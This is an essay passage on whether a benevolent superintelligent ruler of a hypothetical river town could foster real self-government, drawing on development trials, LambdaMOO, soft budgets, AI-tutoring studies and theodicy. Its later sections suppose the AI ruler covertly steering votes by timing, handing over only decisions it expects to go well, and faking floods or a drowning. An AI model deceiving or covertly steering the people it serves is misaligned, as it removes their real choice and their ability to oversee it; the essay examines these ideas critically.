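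The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. All three programmes taught people to choose leaders, hold meetings and manage money together, but the only clear improvement in these trials was in one kind of cooperation, in some of the Liberian communities. Before analysing the 2016 data from Sierra Leone, Casey and colleagues asked 126 experts to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of about 0.25 standard deviations, nearly four times what the study found. Of the 23 academics, 11 predicted exactly zero.

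### The wizards of LambdaMOO

A ruler can fail to hand over power because subordinates delay. LambdaMOO had no such layer of officials. It was a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox, opened to the public in 1990. Thousands of players typed commands to walk around a mansion, talk to one another, build new rooms and write programs that changed how things worked. A few administrators, called wizards, could alter or delete anything in the world, including the players' characters.

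The wizards spent more and more of their time settling quarrels. In December 1992 Curtis announced that they would stop, and would act only as technicians who kept the system running. He called this "the last social decision we make for you", and wrote that there was no longer a place for "wizard-mothers" who disciplined players for their own good. Like Ripon, he wanted both to relieve overworked administrators and to treat the people they governed as capable adults.

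The players now had freedom but no way of reaching a decision. In 1993 a player called Mr. Bungle used a program to make other people's characters appear to perform violent sexual acts. *A Rape in Cyberspace*, by the journalist Julian Dibbell, describes how the players held a long meeting about whether to expel him but came to no agreement. Afterwards one of the wizards deleted the character on his own initiative. Curtis then let any player start a petition, which would go to a vote if it had enough support. The wizards promised to carry out whatever passed if it was clear, lawful and technically possible.

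This gave the players real authority, and they used it to set up a system for arbitrating disputes. But they could not put any of their laws into effect themselves. A wizard had to decide whether a proposal was possible, and then write the program that gave it a precise meaning. Even routine maintenance affected who got what. The computer had limited memory, so somebody had to limit how much each player could build, which was both a technical decision and a judgment about who deserved more room.

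In May 1996 the wizards took back some of the authority they had given up. They said they had been trying to do the impossible, because the line between technical and social decisions "is not a clear one, and never can be". They had been making social decisions all along, and each time players had harassed them for breaking their promise not to. From then on they would openly make decisions with social effects when they thought it necessary.

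This was one unusual community, and its members could leave whenever they liked, but the same difficulty would arise wherever people depend on a ruler's machinery. Suppose the superintelligent ruler hands the river town's government to its council and promises only to look after the pumps. It still has to choose the water level at which the pumps start, which street they drain first, and how much to spend on spare parts. If it asks the council about every setting, the councillors will have to learn hydraulics or rely on its advice. If it makes these choices itself, it will be deciding whose cellar floods. The ruler could reduce the problem by explaining each choice in ordinary language, which the wizards had little time to do, but it would still choose which questions to raise.

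### Too little authority, too little time, or little left to teach

One explanation for these weak results is that the participants had too little authority to learn much from using it. This fits India best, since officials still chaired so many of the boards. Ripon claimed that earlier boards with real power had produced "very gratifying" results, though he gave no figures and was arguing for his own reform. The explanation also partly fits Sierra Leone, where the committees decided how to spend $5,000 but unelected traditional chiefs still controlled land, justice and most other village business. When most of the money stopped, many of the committees had little left to decide.

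The trials cannot confirm this explanation, because they compared villages with and without a programme. To test it, a donor would have to give some villages a say over one grant and others lasting control of something like local taxes. Mill's defenders should still prefer this explanation because, if it is right, the fault lies in the ruler's caution rather than in the idea of learning by governing.

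The trials give less support to the complaint that everybody stopped too soon. If the effects had been growing slowly, the GoBifo villages should have been further ahead in 2016 than in 2009. Their overall lead on institutions rose from 0.028 to 0.066, but the second survey left out the household interviews, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. On questions asked the same way both times, the lead was 0.086 in 2009 and 0.065 in 2016, which shows no sign of growth. However, the villages had only about four years of intensive practice, followed by a lighter phase in which about half of them received another $1,300. The follow-up tested whether a short program had lasting effects, so it can't show what thirty years of uninterrupted self-government would do.

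The evidence from Sierra Leone best fits the possibility that the villages already had much of the ability the programme was trying to create. While publicising the competition for building grants, the researchers asked villagers to nominate people who could write a good proposal, and gave the nominees a short test. They quickly found residents who were much better at managing projects than the chiefs. In 1985, 71% of Sierra Leoneans had never been to school, but younger people had since had far more education. Without encouragement, the chiefs mostly did not put these people in charge. When the researchers publicly encouraged some villages to do so, those villages wrote better proposals and were more likely to win. This encouragement cost less than a tenth as much as GoBifo, which had only made chiefs slightly more willing to delegate.

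Communities can also work together without elections. In *Elections and Collective Action*, Baldwin and Mvukiyehe studied Liberian clans that began to elect their chiefs after the civil wars. Contributions to public goods fell under the new system, perhaps because it weakened customs that had been working.

Even if the villagers already had these abilities, that may not show that people can develop them without self-government. These villages had not been living under a good despot. The state hardly reached them, so they had to provide many of their own public services or go without. On Mill's account, this kind of necessity teaches people to act together. The river town's ruler would have spent years making sure that nobody in the town needed to do this, so its people might have more to learn from a council than the villagers did, and fewer habits to build on.

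## Can people grow strong when a more capable ruler can always step in?

The villagers in Sierra Leone may have learned to manage partly because nobody was going to do it for them. The river town's ruler could do nearly everything better and could take over at any moment. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky describes two ways such help can weaken people. It can be so strong that it "optimizes away the links" between their choices and what happens to them, or they can count on it so much that they stop exerting themselves.

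How hard people try may not match how much their choices matter. If the ruler secretly plans to repair all flood damage, the townspeople may work hard on a wall that makes little difference to how they end up. If the ruler has vowed not to help but nobody believes it, they may not bother to build the wall, even though their choices matter a great deal.

Yudkowsky admits that people have little experience of being looked after by anything much cleverer than themselves. A human helper always leaves some opportunities unused, because the helper overlooks them or cannot act on them. The nearest comparison is with parents, who cannot predict the future or steer their children in detail, yet some of them help so much that their children never become strong. His example is a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, though he adds that not every overhelped child turns out this way.

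### Topping up to a million

The essay's main example is an AI that adds $250 to a woman's earnings to bring them up to a million dollars. Yudkowsky imagines a critic telling her that her work changed nothing, because the AI would have made up any shortfall. She replies that the AI has already handed over its $250 and left, so if she stops working now she will have only $250.

The critic's answer draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very reliable predictor. The predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. People who take only the closed box treat what the predictor did earlier as depending on what they decide now. By the same reasoning, the AI would already have given a million dollars to anyone who would stop working.

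We can make most of the point without the puzzle by writing down the AI's policy. Let *e* be what she earns on her own. If the AI tops up her earnings to $1,000,000, she ends up with whichever is larger, *e* or $1,000,000. Yudkowsky also considers a flat gift of $1,000,000, which would leave her with *e* + $1,000,000.

| Her own earnings | Final total with the top-up | Final total with the flat gift |
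|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The first million dollars she earns add nothing to her total under the top-up, whereas every dollar she earns makes her a dollar richer under the flat gift. The flat gift therefore leaves more of the outcome to her, even though it is 4,000 times as large as the $250.

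A flat gift, such as a trust fund, stays the same whatever the recipient does, but it may still lead her to stop trying. Someone with a million dollars in the bank has less need of the next thousand and may reasonably choose to work less. Similarly, if the ruler gave the town an enormous grant every year whatever the town did, the council's choices would keep their full effect, but people might stop coming to the meetings.

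Yudkowsky also notes that an AI might give the flat million because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750, in which case it would be steering her as tightly as before. Two AIs could therefore do the same thing and only one of them interfere, depending on how each reached its decision. He accepts this odd result because people may care how something came about as well as what it was. A reader's comment under the essay proposes a simpler test: what would the AI have done if she had worked more or less hard? This test suits the river town better because it concerns the ruler's policy, and the townspeople might learn something about that policy from the ruler's record.

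### A promise the ruler will want to break

The simplest policy would be to tell the town it will get no help. Suppose the town has an even chance of one serious flood in the next thirty years. The flood would do $10 million of damage, which a $3 million wall would prevent. If the town expects to bear the whole loss, the wall saves it $5 million on average and is worth building.

If the townspeople think there is a probability *q* that the ruler will pay for everything after all, the wall is worth only (1 − *q*) × $5 million to them. That is less than it costs once *q* passes 40%, so they could think the ruler will probably keep its word and still decide against the wall.

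The townspeople also have good reason to doubt the ruler's promise not to help. Before a flood, the ruler wants them to believe it so that they build the wall. Once their homes have flooded, it is too late for the promise to make them build, and a benevolent ruler will see that helping them would do more good than refusing. The townspeople can work this out years in advance. Economists call this a *commitment problem*. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives nearly the same example, in which a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain and refuses to put up dams there. People build anyway, because they know that the government will protect the houses once they exist.

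The ruler's kindness is what makes its promise hard to believe. A callous ruler could make the same threat and nobody would doubt it.

But a superintelligent ruler may be better placed than a human government to keep a promise not to step in. If it governs a thousand towns for centuries, rescuing one today makes its promise less believable in the others. A minister who may be out of office by the next flood has less reason to worry about that. The ruler might also reason like people who take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, choosing the best overall policy and following it even when a particular refusal looks harmful. The townspeople would still need some way to know this, and the most convincing evidence would be another town that it had left to clean up alone, which it might not be able to justify.

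### Soft budgets

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described how organisations behave when they can count on rescue. In socialist Hungary, state firms that lost money seldom closed, because the authorities found them a subsidy, a tax concession or a new loan. Kornai said that such firms had a *soft budget constraint*. A firm has a hard one if it must shrink or close when it cannot cover its costs. Managers with soft budgets had less reason to cut waste and more reason to win favour with the officials who handed out money. This was true even if their firms had never been rescued, as long as they expected rescue.

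This suggests that the townspeople might become very good at presenting their troubles to the ruler, rather than idle. That takes some political skill, but a different skill from deciding what to do about a river.

Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, studied the 1,408 discretionary transfers that Sweden's central government made to local governments between 1979 and 1992. He estimates that a local government increased its debt by more than 20% on average when it went from a hard budget constraint to a soft one, meaning that it could expect a bailout. These were experienced, elected councils in a long-established democracy, so practice in self-government evidently does not make people indifferent to the prospect of rescue.

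Nobody can directly observe what a council expected, so the estimate depends on how well Pettersson-Lidbom inferred it. More debt also doesn't show that councillors had lost any ability. They may have known how to balance a budget but seen little point in doing so. If so, they could become careful again as soon as the government stopped rescuing them. To find out whether dependable help leaves people less capable, researchers have to test them without it.

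### The senior doctor on the ward round

Hospitals have to let trainee doctors make decisions while protecting patients from their mistakes. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a nine-month randomised trial of how closely senior doctors should supervise them. Twenty-two senior doctors and 188 trainees at a large teaching hospital took part. Each senior doctor provided two levels of supervision at different times, and at the closer level joined the trainees on their rounds.

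In one study, closer supervision of resident physicians did not significantly reduce medical errors. The most junior trainees spoke less when the senior doctor was there, according to *Closer supervision of resident physicians doesn't curb medical errors, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. MDedge reports that trainees also felt less efficient and less able to make independent decisions.

The trial helps separate the effect of a reserve power from the effect of its holder's constant presence. Trainees with less supervision still worked under senior doctors who could overrule them, but they felt more independent, apparently because nobody senior stood beside them at each bed. This fits Lord Ripon's view that officials should control a local board from outside instead of presiding over it. A ruler could keep its power to intervene and still do less harm by staying out of council meetings.

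But the trainees reported only how independent they felt, which doesn't show whether they were better doctors five years later. The hospital's training programme also emphasised autonomy, so its trainees may have minded supervision more than others would. And a senior doctor is only somewhat better than a trainee. If the supervisor were never wrong, closer supervision would presumably prevent many errors, and it would be much harder to justify sending the supervisor away.

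### When the answer is one click away

Recent trials of AI assistance come closer to that situation, though they test advice more than rescue, since the AI helps before people decide instead of repairing the damage afterwards. On the small tasks in these trials, some of the assistants practically never made mistakes.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults problems in fractions or reading comprehension. Some could use a chatbot that had been given the solutions to the fraction problems, and they could get an answer by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. People could skip a problem, but wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping is a fairly direct sign of giving up.

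| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had copied the chatbot's answers. The second experiment corrected this by testing everybody first, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems in that experiment could be due to chance. But in all three experiments, people who had relied on AI help for a quarter of an hour did worse without it than people who had never had it, and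 in two they clearly gave up more often. This matches Yudkowsky's prediction about help that people think is reliable, though nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

In the second experiment, most of the people with the chatbot said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

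In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) controlled the kind of AI help students received in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot and did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI. Another group used a version instructed to protect learning, for example by giving teacher-written hints instead of solutions, and did 127% better than students without AI. When both groups lost access, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The protective version largely removed this harm, but it did not make students much better at working alone.

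A ruler that judged the town by the plans it made with help could therefore be badly misled. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students learning to write proofs got better homework marks with AI support, but showed no detectable advantage in an exam they took without it.

Other trials have found that AI help improves what people can do alone. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without help straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also calculate an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other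 studies. So people do not generally learn less when a capable helper is nearby.

What the helper does seems to matter more. Most of the students in this experiment used AI to explain things. The few who had it write their essays got much better marks for them, but wrote no better than students without AI when they worked alone a week later. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered some learners away from simply collecting answers, which raised later scores in four of them. The people of the river town may likewise learn much more from a ruler that explains how embankments fail than from one that supplies a finished plan.

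Learners do not reliably choose the useful kind of help. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess students the same AI training programme for twelve weeks. It alerted all of them when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing the move. Half the students also had a button that showed them the best move. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, students with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. Students with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and eleven times a game by the last. They also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing the button made winning less satisfying.

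The students knew the option had a drawback. One, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, said that it "won't win me games against humans later on". The difference between the groups was still there weeks after the training ended. Nobody trained without AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether the alerts themselves helped, but it does show how much one extra button can reduce learning.

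This suggests that a ruler should decide for itself when to help, which defenders of staged self-government may welcome. But deciding when to ask for advice is part of governing. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), low-achieving physics students did better when they had to use AI hints. High-achieving students gained nothing from compulsory hints, and their ability to manage their own learning fell by 0.48 standard deviations. In a second experiment, high achievers did better when they controlled the help themselves. A ruler that decides when to help could therefore improve the townspeople's results while weakening their habit of judging when they need advice.

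Some evidence suggests that people can also lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and other things may have changed over the same period.

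The chess students at least expected to play human opponents without the button. Townspeople whose ruler will never leave may ask for help sooner, and they will seldom find out how much relying on it has held back their own abilities.

### Help that behaves like gravity

Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence improve the rules of the world and then stop intervening. People will pray to anything that resembles a god, he says, but nobody prays to gravity to ignore their aeroplane; they learn how gravity works and design the wings accordingly. He compares such rules to legal precedent, which lets people predict what courts will do and make plans. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it, though he thinks its programmers should not build in this preference of his.

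For the river town, such a rule might be that the dam upstream always keeps the water below a certain height, whatever the town has built. The ruler would not have to resist the temptation to help during a flood. The townspeople could learn the rule and plan around it, and pleading would not change it.

How much this teaches them depends on where the ruler sets the river's maximum height. If the river can never rise above the quay, they have nothing left to decide. If it can rise a metre above the quay, the wall still matters, although nobody has to drown.

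The rule also has to be simple. Yudkowsky concedes that modern legal systems do badly at this, since no one person can know all the regulations. A commenter on his essay suggests a constitutional requirement that one person be able to read the entire law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Another reader objects that the rules people actually want refer to complicated things. A dam can enforce a limit on the height of a river, but a rule that nobody shall suffer serious hardship needs a mind to decide what counts as serious, and people can ask that mind for help.

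### Paying for floods without paying for mistakes

A ruler could instead let the town bear ordinary losses and step in only when losses pass a fixed threshold, like an insurance policy with a large excess. This can push people towards the wrong plan, even though small floods would teach them something and no flood would ruin them.

Suppose two plans cost the same. An embankment stops all small floods, but about once in fifty years the river bursts through and does $20 million of damage. Giving the river more room allows a flood that does $1 million of damage every ten years and one that does $5 million every fifty. The table shows the town's average yearly loss under three policies.

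| Who pays | Embankment | Room for the river |
|---|---|---|
| The town pays for everything | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| The ruler pays everything above $2 million per flood | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| The ruler pays half of everything above $2 million per flood | $220,000 | $170,000 |

Without outside help, a town that wants to minimize its average losses should give the river room. If the ruler covers all losses above the threshold, the town should build the embankment instead, because the ruler will pay for nearly all of the disaster that the embankment makes possible. If the town has to pay half of the losses above the threshold, it again has a reason to give the river room, but its worst flood will cost it $11 million instead of $2 million. More generous help protects people better but teaches them less about the largest risks.

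Yudkowsky's flat gift suggests a better design. The ruler could pay a fixed sum whenever the river reached a certain height, regardless of the damage. If it paid $5 million for the fifty-year flood, a town that had made room for the river would break even, and one with a burst embankment would be $15 million short. The difference between the plans would be as large as if nobody had helped. Insurers already sell cover that pays according to the strength of a storm. But the ruler would still want to send more to the town that was $15 million short.

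A more capable ruler could also make extra help conditional. *Assist or desist?* (Dietrichson and Ellegård, 2015) describes how the Swedish government offered grants to 36 municipalities in financial trouble, but required each to cut its costs and balance its budget first. The municipalities had to make some of the difficult decisions themselves before the money arrived. Conditions work less well in an emergency, when people need help before there is time for reform.

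Charging for advice or delaying it is the equivalent of an excess. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) charged people points for each hint on a logic puzzle in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Every hint was correct. People charged 0.1 points per hint asked for 6.7 hints on average, and those charged 0.18 asked for 3.3. The table shows how much faster each group worked without help at the end than at the beginning.

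| Help available during practice | Improvement, in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| Expensive hints | 1.66 |
| Cheap hints | 1.32 |

The pattern is expected, but only 124 people took part and the differences could fairly easily be due to chance. In further analysis, the number of hints mattered less than how long people thought for themselves before asking. *HelpCoach* (2026) supports this in a small study of an AI helper that steers learners towards asking for the particular help they need. People who used the helper remembered more than a comparison group did.

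Simply making people wait for help may not work, however. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected students to learn more if they had to read a textbook for ten minutes before they could consult an AI tutor. Students who could consult it from the start did better by 0.21 standard deviations, though the evidence for that difference is weak. Those who had to wait asked the tutor a flurry of questions as soon as it became available. So the ruler might do better to answer the council's questions about rivers at any time, but comment on a flood plan only after the council has drafted one.

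### Stepping back for good

Medicine relies mainly on withdrawing supervision gradually. *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* describes American rules under which supervision starts direct and becomes more distant as trainees earn trust, until they practise alone. The ruler could do the same with the town, checking every drain at first and later only the dam. Trainees tend to want less supervision than their seniors want to give, and a ruler that always sees the next mistake coming would find it even harder to step back. A published timetable would help, because the town could prepare for each step. Unlike a trainee's supervision, though, the town's would never end completely, because the ruler would keep checking the dam.

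The ruler might also bind itself. It could dismantle its pumps, or put the relief fund under the control of a dozen neighbouring towns that would have to agree before spending any of it. Either step would make its promise not to rescue the townspeople more believable. Dismantling the pumps is a crude solution, since the ruler might need them to fight a fire. A superintelligence could also probably build better pumps within days, so the townspeople would need some assurance that it couldn't, or wouldn't, undo the limit.

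If the ruler can undo the limit, the limit is only a promise, but if it can't, it no longer has final authority over floods, and the town governs itself in that respect. This is close to Mill's remark that a despotism avoids the effects of despotism only as far as it agrees not to be one. A binding limit would also answer, for floods at least, his complaint that people have their liberty only because the ruler allows it. It may therefore be the most promising remedy, but it works by giving the townspeople real authority instead of staging it for them.

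### A ruler that knows how the vote will go

Suppose the ruler does bind itself, and the town votes for the embankment. Yudkowsky argues that the town still made the decision, even if the ruler knew beforehand how it would vote. People are part of the physical world, so their choices can be predictable and still determine the outcome. A husband still chooses his own meal at a restaurant even if his wife knows exactly what he will order.

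The trouble begins when the ruler uses its predictions to choose the outcome. It has to set a date for the vote and describe the plans in some order. If it predicts well enough, it may know that a vote in March, just after the thaw, will favour buying out the low-lying houses, and that a vote in August will favour the embankment. If it picks March to get the buyout, the townspeople have carried out its decision. They would never find out, because every speech and ballot would be genuine.

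We can apply the reader's test by asking whether the ruler would have set the same date if the townspeople had been leaning the other way. If it would have moved the vote to keep the result it wanted, the result didn't depend on them. To leave the decision to them, it would have to set dates and wording by a rule that ignores who will win, such as always voting on the first Sunday in May, or let the council set them. The ruler could know the result in advance and still leave the decision to the townspeople, provided it didn't act on what it knew.

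This kind of steering might do little damage to what people learn. A chess student can learn a lot from a game that a strong engine could have predicted move by move. Townspeople who argue over the embankment for six weeks get practice in weighing costs and hearing one another out, even if the ruler decided how long the argument would last. They may lose something if they find out about the steering, since their sense of being able to act would turn out to rest on a mistake.

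But a ruler that predicts well can also steer by choosing which decisions to hand over. It could give the town only decisions it expects the town to get right. It would never have to overrule or rescue anyone, and the town would build up an excellent record. The townspeople would conclude they were good at governing, but they would have had no practice at noticing that a plan was failing, admitting it to the people who had opposed it, and putting it right. To give them that practice, the ruler would have to hand over some decisions it expected them to get wrong.

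## Must the ruler allow people to do real harm?

If the ruler lets the town make a decision it expects the town to get wrong, it knows that somebody's kitchen will probably flood and that it could have prevented the flood. A benevolent ruler would need a good reason to let this happen. Philosophers of religion have long argued about a similar problem, why a good and all-powerful God would let people suffer and hurt one another. John Hick answered that people could not otherwise grow morally, and Richard Swinburne answered that they could not otherwise have serious responsibility for one another. We can ask whether these answers would excuse an AI without deciding whether they excuse God.

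### A world where knives turn to paper

An extract from Hick's *Philosophy of Religion* (1963) gives the core of the argument he later developed at length in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He says sceptics imagine God to be like a man building a cage for a pet, who would make it as comfortable as he could. Hick thinks God made the world for "soul-making", in which unfinished people grow by dealing freely with difficulties.

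He then imagines a world where pain is impossible. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, a robbed safe would fill up again, and a falling climber would float to the ground. There could be no science, because the laws of nature would keep changing to protect people. Nobody would need to work or worry about anyone else.

1. God wants people to develop good characters through their own free choices, and not merely to be comfortable.
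2. People can develop courage, generosity and unselfishness only where there are real dangers and needs.
3. A world in which nothing could hurt anyone would contain no real dangers or needs.
4. So God could not achieve this purpose in a world where nothing could hurt anyone.

A ruler that wanted its people to become public-spirited could use this argument almost unchanged. But the conclusion rules out only a perfectly safe world. Hick himself says nobody can show that each particular pain does some good. He compares our world with a paradise, and the ruler has many options in between.

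### The elder son

In *The Problem of Evil*, Swinburne (1995) describes a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but says he will watch the elder son closely and step in the moment the boy does anything wrong. The son could fairly reply that he isn't really sharing his father's work. Swinburne thinks a God who let people do only good to one another would be like this father. On his view, someone who can decide whether to give another person a camcorder, but cannot hurt them or limit their education, doesn't have much responsibility for them.

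1. It is very good for people to have serious responsibility for one another.
2. They have it only if they can do one another serious harm as well as good.
3. Not even God can give people a free choice about doing harm and also guarantee that they never choose it.
4. God has the right to allow the harm, and the good is great enough to justify the risk.
5. So a good God may allow people to harm one another.

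Hick values danger for how it shapes people. Swinburne thinks responsibility is worth having in itself, so the elder son gains something as soon as his father leaves the room, even if he never grows any wiser. That doesn't help settle Mill's prediction about what becomes of people. But Swinburne also claims, following Aristotle, that people become just by doing just acts and that each good choice makes the next one easier.

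In *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), Swinburne says there may be a good case for social workers keeping an eye on families in difficulty, even though this takes some responsibility away from the parents. He claims only that there is a trade-off, because giving some people more responsibility makes harm to others more likely.

### Would smaller harms do?

Swinburne considers the objection that people could learn as much from milder troubles, such as accidents that disable people for a year or two but not for life, and diseases that never kill. He calls such a world a "toy-world", where things matter "but not very much" and God still makes the real choices. He also thinks that selfish people who ignore ordinary troubles sometimes change their lives when they see terrible ones.

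His other reply is that every evil makes some good possible, so removing one always loses some good, as removing a grain of sand makes a heap slightly smaller. This argument is too broad to be useful to a ruler, since it counts against building any flood wall. It also doesn't show that the good lost is as large as the harm avoided, especially where people already have plenty of other troubles to practise on. For example, people don't seem to have become less compassionate since smallpox disappeared in the 1970s.

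The philosopher David Lewis, an atheist who wished the religious argument some success, pressed the objection further in *Evil for Freedom's Sake?* (1993). He asked why God didn't put Stalin in a playpen, where he could have chosen any evil he liked without hurting anyone. Stalin need not have known that the playpen was there. Lewis suggested that Stalin's freedom would then have mattered much less, because so little would have depended on it. He applied this answer by writing God's reply to a prisoner who prays for release from the Gulag. God refuses, because if he had been ready to free the prisoner, the man's fate would not have depended on Stalin. Lewis was undecided about whether this was monstrous.

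Lewis also points out that a choice can matter a great deal without anyone being tempted to do wrong. Suppose dirt has slowly covered a splendid painting and made it splendid in a different way. Whoever decides whether to clean it will lose something irreplaceable, but neither choice is evil. The ruler could give the town many choices like this, such as whether the quay should have a market or a row of trees. These choices would give people practice in weighing one good thing against another, but not in resisting temptations like the cheap embankment, which saves the town money by flooding the farmers.

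### Suffering that teaches nobody

A flood can drown a baby or leave a man too frightened to sleep when it rains. *God and the Problem of Evil* accepts Hick's premises about how souls develop but argues that they cannot justify either the kinds or the amount of evil we see.

Hick has two replies. In the 1966 book he argues that pointless suffering has a use, because people would feel little compassion if they knew that everyone who suffered deserved it or would benefit from it. Swinburne makes a similar point about fire. If it hurt only those who could still escape, other people would have less reason to rescue those who couldn't. This is a difficulty for a ruler that plans to allow only instructive floods, because townspeople who knew that every flood was for the victims' own good might not help them.

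Hick's other reply is that soul-making continues after death. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, he says that nobody can hope to state a Christian theodicy (a justification of God in the face of evil) without taking life after death seriously. An AI ruler can't use this reply because it can't offer the baby an afterlife.

The people who suffer are also often not the people who learn. Swinburne accepts this, and in a passage quoted in *Problem of Evil* he calls some of those who suffer "victims of the system". He replies that being of use to others is a great good for a person, even one who never chose it. He mentions unemployed people who have enough to live on but feel useless, and families who take some comfort when a fatal rail crash leads to better signals.

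These examples only partly support him. The unemployed want to do something useful, which is different from wanting to serve as a lesson. Swinburne grants that the families still normally think the death was bad on balance. A woman whose kitchen has flooded may be glad that the council learned something about culverts, but she would surely have preferred it to learn some other way.

### A ruler that did not make the world

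Swinburne's argument depends heavily on God's right to allow harm. He thinks a parent may let his younger son suffer a little for the brother's good, but may not do the same to a stranger's son, because his own child owes him so much of what is good in his life. Everybody, on Swinburne's view, owes God far more. An AI ruler did not create the townspeople or bring them up, and most of what they value was there before it arrived.

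Swinburne counts the state as a carer, like parents and teachers, and says that carers' rights shrink as the people in their care become competent. He adds that carers may not make unselfish decisions for someone else. A woman can give up her house for the good of the town, but her guardian cannot give it up for her. Swinburne exempts God from this rule, because God decides what lives people will have before there is anyone to consult. Times Higher Education's *God's less social side*, a review of the book, objects that a "very limited" right for human carers becomes practically unlimited for God. Even if the exemption holds for God, the ruler cannot claim it, because the townspeople already exist. So by Swinburne's rules, the ruler may not sacrifice one resident's house to educate the others.

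Speaks (2006), in *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil*, considers the related complaint that a God who makes one person suffer for another's freedom is like an evil doctor. He lists two differences: God has an authority that the doctor lacks, and God could not have asked us beforehand which world we preferred. The ruler, unlike God, can ask the townspeople which risks they are willing to run, and they can ask it to stop. If they vote for complete protection and it refuses for the sake of their development, it will overrule a collective decision in order to teach them to make such decisions.

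In one respect, the ruler has a better excuse than God for allowing harm. Lewis notes that an all-powerful being can make anything follow from anything, so it never has to use a harmful means to a good end unless the two are *logically* connected. The ruler is limited by cause and effect, and if people develop only by making mistakes that hurt, the ruler can't make them wise without allowing those mistakes. But the claim that people develop only this way needs evidence.

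The ruler's reliability also matters. Lewis asks why we should rescue victims if it is right for God to leave them to their fate. He reports the philosopher John Bishop's answer that human rescuers often fail, so our help still leaves wrongdoers able to do real harm. A superintelligent ruler would seldom fail, which gives it more reason to hold back than a human rescuer has. But Lewis was also puzzled that the wrongdoer's freedom seems to count for nothing when we decide whether to rescue someone. If a policeman should give that freedom no weight, it's hard to see why a machine should let someone die to preserve it.

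Chen's *Is God a Free-Range Parent?* raises another problem for the comparison with parents, who let children fail partly because the children will one day have to manage alone. If God always protected people, they would have no adversity to persevere through and so would not need perseverance. The same is true of people in a town whose ruler will never leave. Mill's defenders can reply that these capacities are worth having anyway, or that the ruler might one day break down. But as Chen points out, even parents who believe in letting children roam will presumably step in when a child is about to cause great harm.

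### Floods that never happened

The ruler might try to get the benefits of real harm by faking it. It could let the town choose the embankment, then show everyone convincing pictures of ruined farms downstream while the real farms stayed dry. Elster discussed secret purposes, but here the ruler would be lying about what happened, not just about why it set up the vote. Whether the deceived townspeople would develop the capacities of self-government is a separate question from whether the ruler would wrong them.

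Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), might seem to show that the capacities of self-government would not develop in a staged setting. The machine gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain kind of person, but that someone who has long been in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind.

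But the deceived townspeople, unlike someone in a tank, really argue with one another, give up evenings, and vote to spend their own money on strangers. Only the strangers' trouble is false. Swinburne accepts that we would plausibly have just as much opportunity to show our commitment to good or evil if other people only seemed to be in pain. The jury experiments also suggest that a good cover story can make people treat an invented case as real, though those stories had to last only about an hour.

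The deception would be harder to keep up over many years. Someone who cared about the farmers might want to visit them, and the ruler would have to stop her or fill the valley with actors. The staging would also become harder to keep secret the better it worked as an education, because the ruler would have to mislead whoever was best at checking official figures, and a town capable of governing itself should have plenty of such people.

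Faking losses would be harder still inside the town, where people know one another. If the ruler moved a man elsewhere and pretended he had drowned, the man would lose his friends and their grief would be real, so the ruler would cause serious harm while trying to avoid it.

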